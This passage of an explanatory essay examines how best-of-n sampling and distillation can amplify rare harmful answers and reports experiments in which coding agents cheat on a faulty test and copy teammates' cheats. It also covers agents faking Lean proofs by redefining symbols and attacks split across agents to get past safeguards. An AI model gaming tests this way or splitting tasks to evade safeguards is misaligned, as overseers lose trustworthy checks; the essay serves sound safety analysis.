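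Shah stood by his view. He had long expected the first powerful AI systems to be expensive to run, and he thought a model that does better when it thinks for longer was very different from a network that contains an explicit goal. In such a network, someone could replace the goal and the same search would pursue the new one. He seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would work that way.

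The critics answered that people can already redirect a reasoning model by changing its prompt or the program that evaluates its answers. Shah agreed, but said this was equally true of ordinary chatbots. If it remained true of superintelligent systems, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem.

Some people think varying how much computation a model uses could help with safety. A developer could give a model that has already passed its safety tests 100 times the usual computation to preview what its successor will do with an ordinary amount. Dangerous abilities might then appear one at a time instead of all at once in a new model. The preview could itself be dangerous, although asking the model for a design is less risky than letting it carry out the design.

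Written reasoning is hard to classify as search inside or outside the model. People can log it, as they can log the candidates in best-of-n. But the text may not match the computation that produced the answer, so a harmless-looking log is weaker evidence of safety than a complete list of candidates would be.

### Rare answers that score highest

Best-of-n also has a problem that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful and that the scorer ranks harmful answers above all others. Best-of-n then returns a harmful answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

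1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The scorer's attitude to harm makes an enormous difference, as the table shows.

| Answers sampled | Harmful answers score highest | Score unrelated to harm | Harmful answers score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

The outcome in the worst column is plausible. A program can pass all its tests by overwriting them, and a rater may prefer a flattering lie to an unwelcome truth.

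Testing the model one answer at a time could easily miss this. A tester who reads 500 single answers has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful ones. A company might then release the model with best-of-1,000, which returns a harmful answer to most questions. If the tester instead runs best-of-1,000 on five questions, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is 0.7%.

Those five runs draw 5,000 samples, and reading all of them would be exactly as likely to reveal the problem. Testing the whole procedure takes less reading, because the scorer ranks the harmful answers first and the tester reads only five. Testers therefore need to run a system with as many samples as it will draw in use. A customer who can raise that number can take the system beyond the tested range.

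### When outside search moves into the model

Drawing 1,000 samples for every question takes a lot of compute, so developers have a good reason to distil the winning answers into the model. In the example above, 63% of the winning answers are harmful, so a model that imitated them perfectly would give harmful answers 63% of the time. It would draw only one sample per question, so there would be no log of rejected candidates.

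Repeating the process also removes the limit on how far selection can move a model. One round of best-of-1,000 can make an answer up to 1,000 times more likely. If the developer distils the winners into a new model and runs best-of-1,000 again, the combined limit is a million. After five rounds it is 10¹⁵, which exceeds the factor of 10¹³ that selection alone could not achieve. The developer still has the training logs, but nobody can assume that the final model resembles the original.

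DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, was an early example. It looks ahead through possible moves, then trains its network to predict the moves the search favoured. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the network has learned to search or only imitates the results of searching. The two kinds of network could choose the same moves in familiar positions but might fail differently in unfamiliar ones.

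Paul Christiano has proposed using a similar cycle to make AI safer. People work with AI systems to produce better answers than either could alone, and a new model then learns to give those answers directly, a step called distillation. In an exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky said he would expect such schemes to fail at distillation, if they got that far. A model trained to imitate another can match it on the training questions and differ elsewhere. This happened with Tsilivis and colleagues' networks when they learned to skip their written steps.

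### Agents that see each other's work

Best-of-n calculations assume that samples are independent, but samples from agents that work in teams often aren't. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions banned special treatment of test inputs and told agents that couldn't complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could either submit a correct program that failed the test or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' programs, usually with labels showing which ones the automatic check had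 accepted.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

The teammate's example accounts for only part of the gap between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence stating that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A separate experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

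| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the programs, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Agents may take an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

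To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same problem for several rounds and saw the previous programs of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds.

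The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that assigned records to agents, but both support the same conclusion. Neither shows that the habit lasts, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

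Even so, the results undermine forecasts based on one agent at a time. If ten agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that a particular nine would all cheat would be about 4 in 100 billion. If one agent's cheat is accepted and each of the other nine then has a 94% chance of copying it, the chance that all nine cheat is 57%. The limit of n times doesn't help here either, because it describes repeated samples from one prompt, and each new entry in the record changes the prompt.

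A case at Google DeepMind suggests that agents can start cheating without anyone planting the first example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents were writing Lean proofs, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivial without changing its text. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs while browsing the library for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Lean verified the proofs it received, but the surrounding procedure didn't check that the theorems kept their original meaning.

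Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often don't carry over from single agents to groups. He cites hackers who split an attack among several agents to get past safeguards. Each agent's log might contain nothing alarming, so reviewers would also need to see how the agents' tasks fit together.

### What to measure

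People who favour search outside the model have reason to evaluate the whole procedure at its largest sampling budget. They can read the highest-scoring candidates and a random sample of the rest, and measure how much the model has changed after each round of distillation. Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work, and labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

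In Shah and Yudkowsky's exchange, Shah proposed having AI assistants search for inputs that make a system behave badly. Developers could use these inputs to test their other safety methods or to train the system. The assistants could also describe parts of a network in words so that people could understand how it works.

Yudkowsky hoped that Redwood Research would train a model to avoid violence in its text, then change the inputs enough to reveal what it had learned in place of the rule its developers intended. He also suggested checking whether a network's internal activity leaves the range it occupied in training. With Ngo, he discussed raising a system's limits slowly and no further than the task requires, which lets evaluators measure its behaviour at each setting.

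Yudkowsky didn't expect such measurements to be enough. He thought better tools might give people stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but no way to change the plan. Shah replied that training on the bad inputs would be one way to change the system. Yudkowsky regarded that as another clever trick that would probably fall short. They disagreed more about whether anyone could fix the problems the measurements found than about what to measure.
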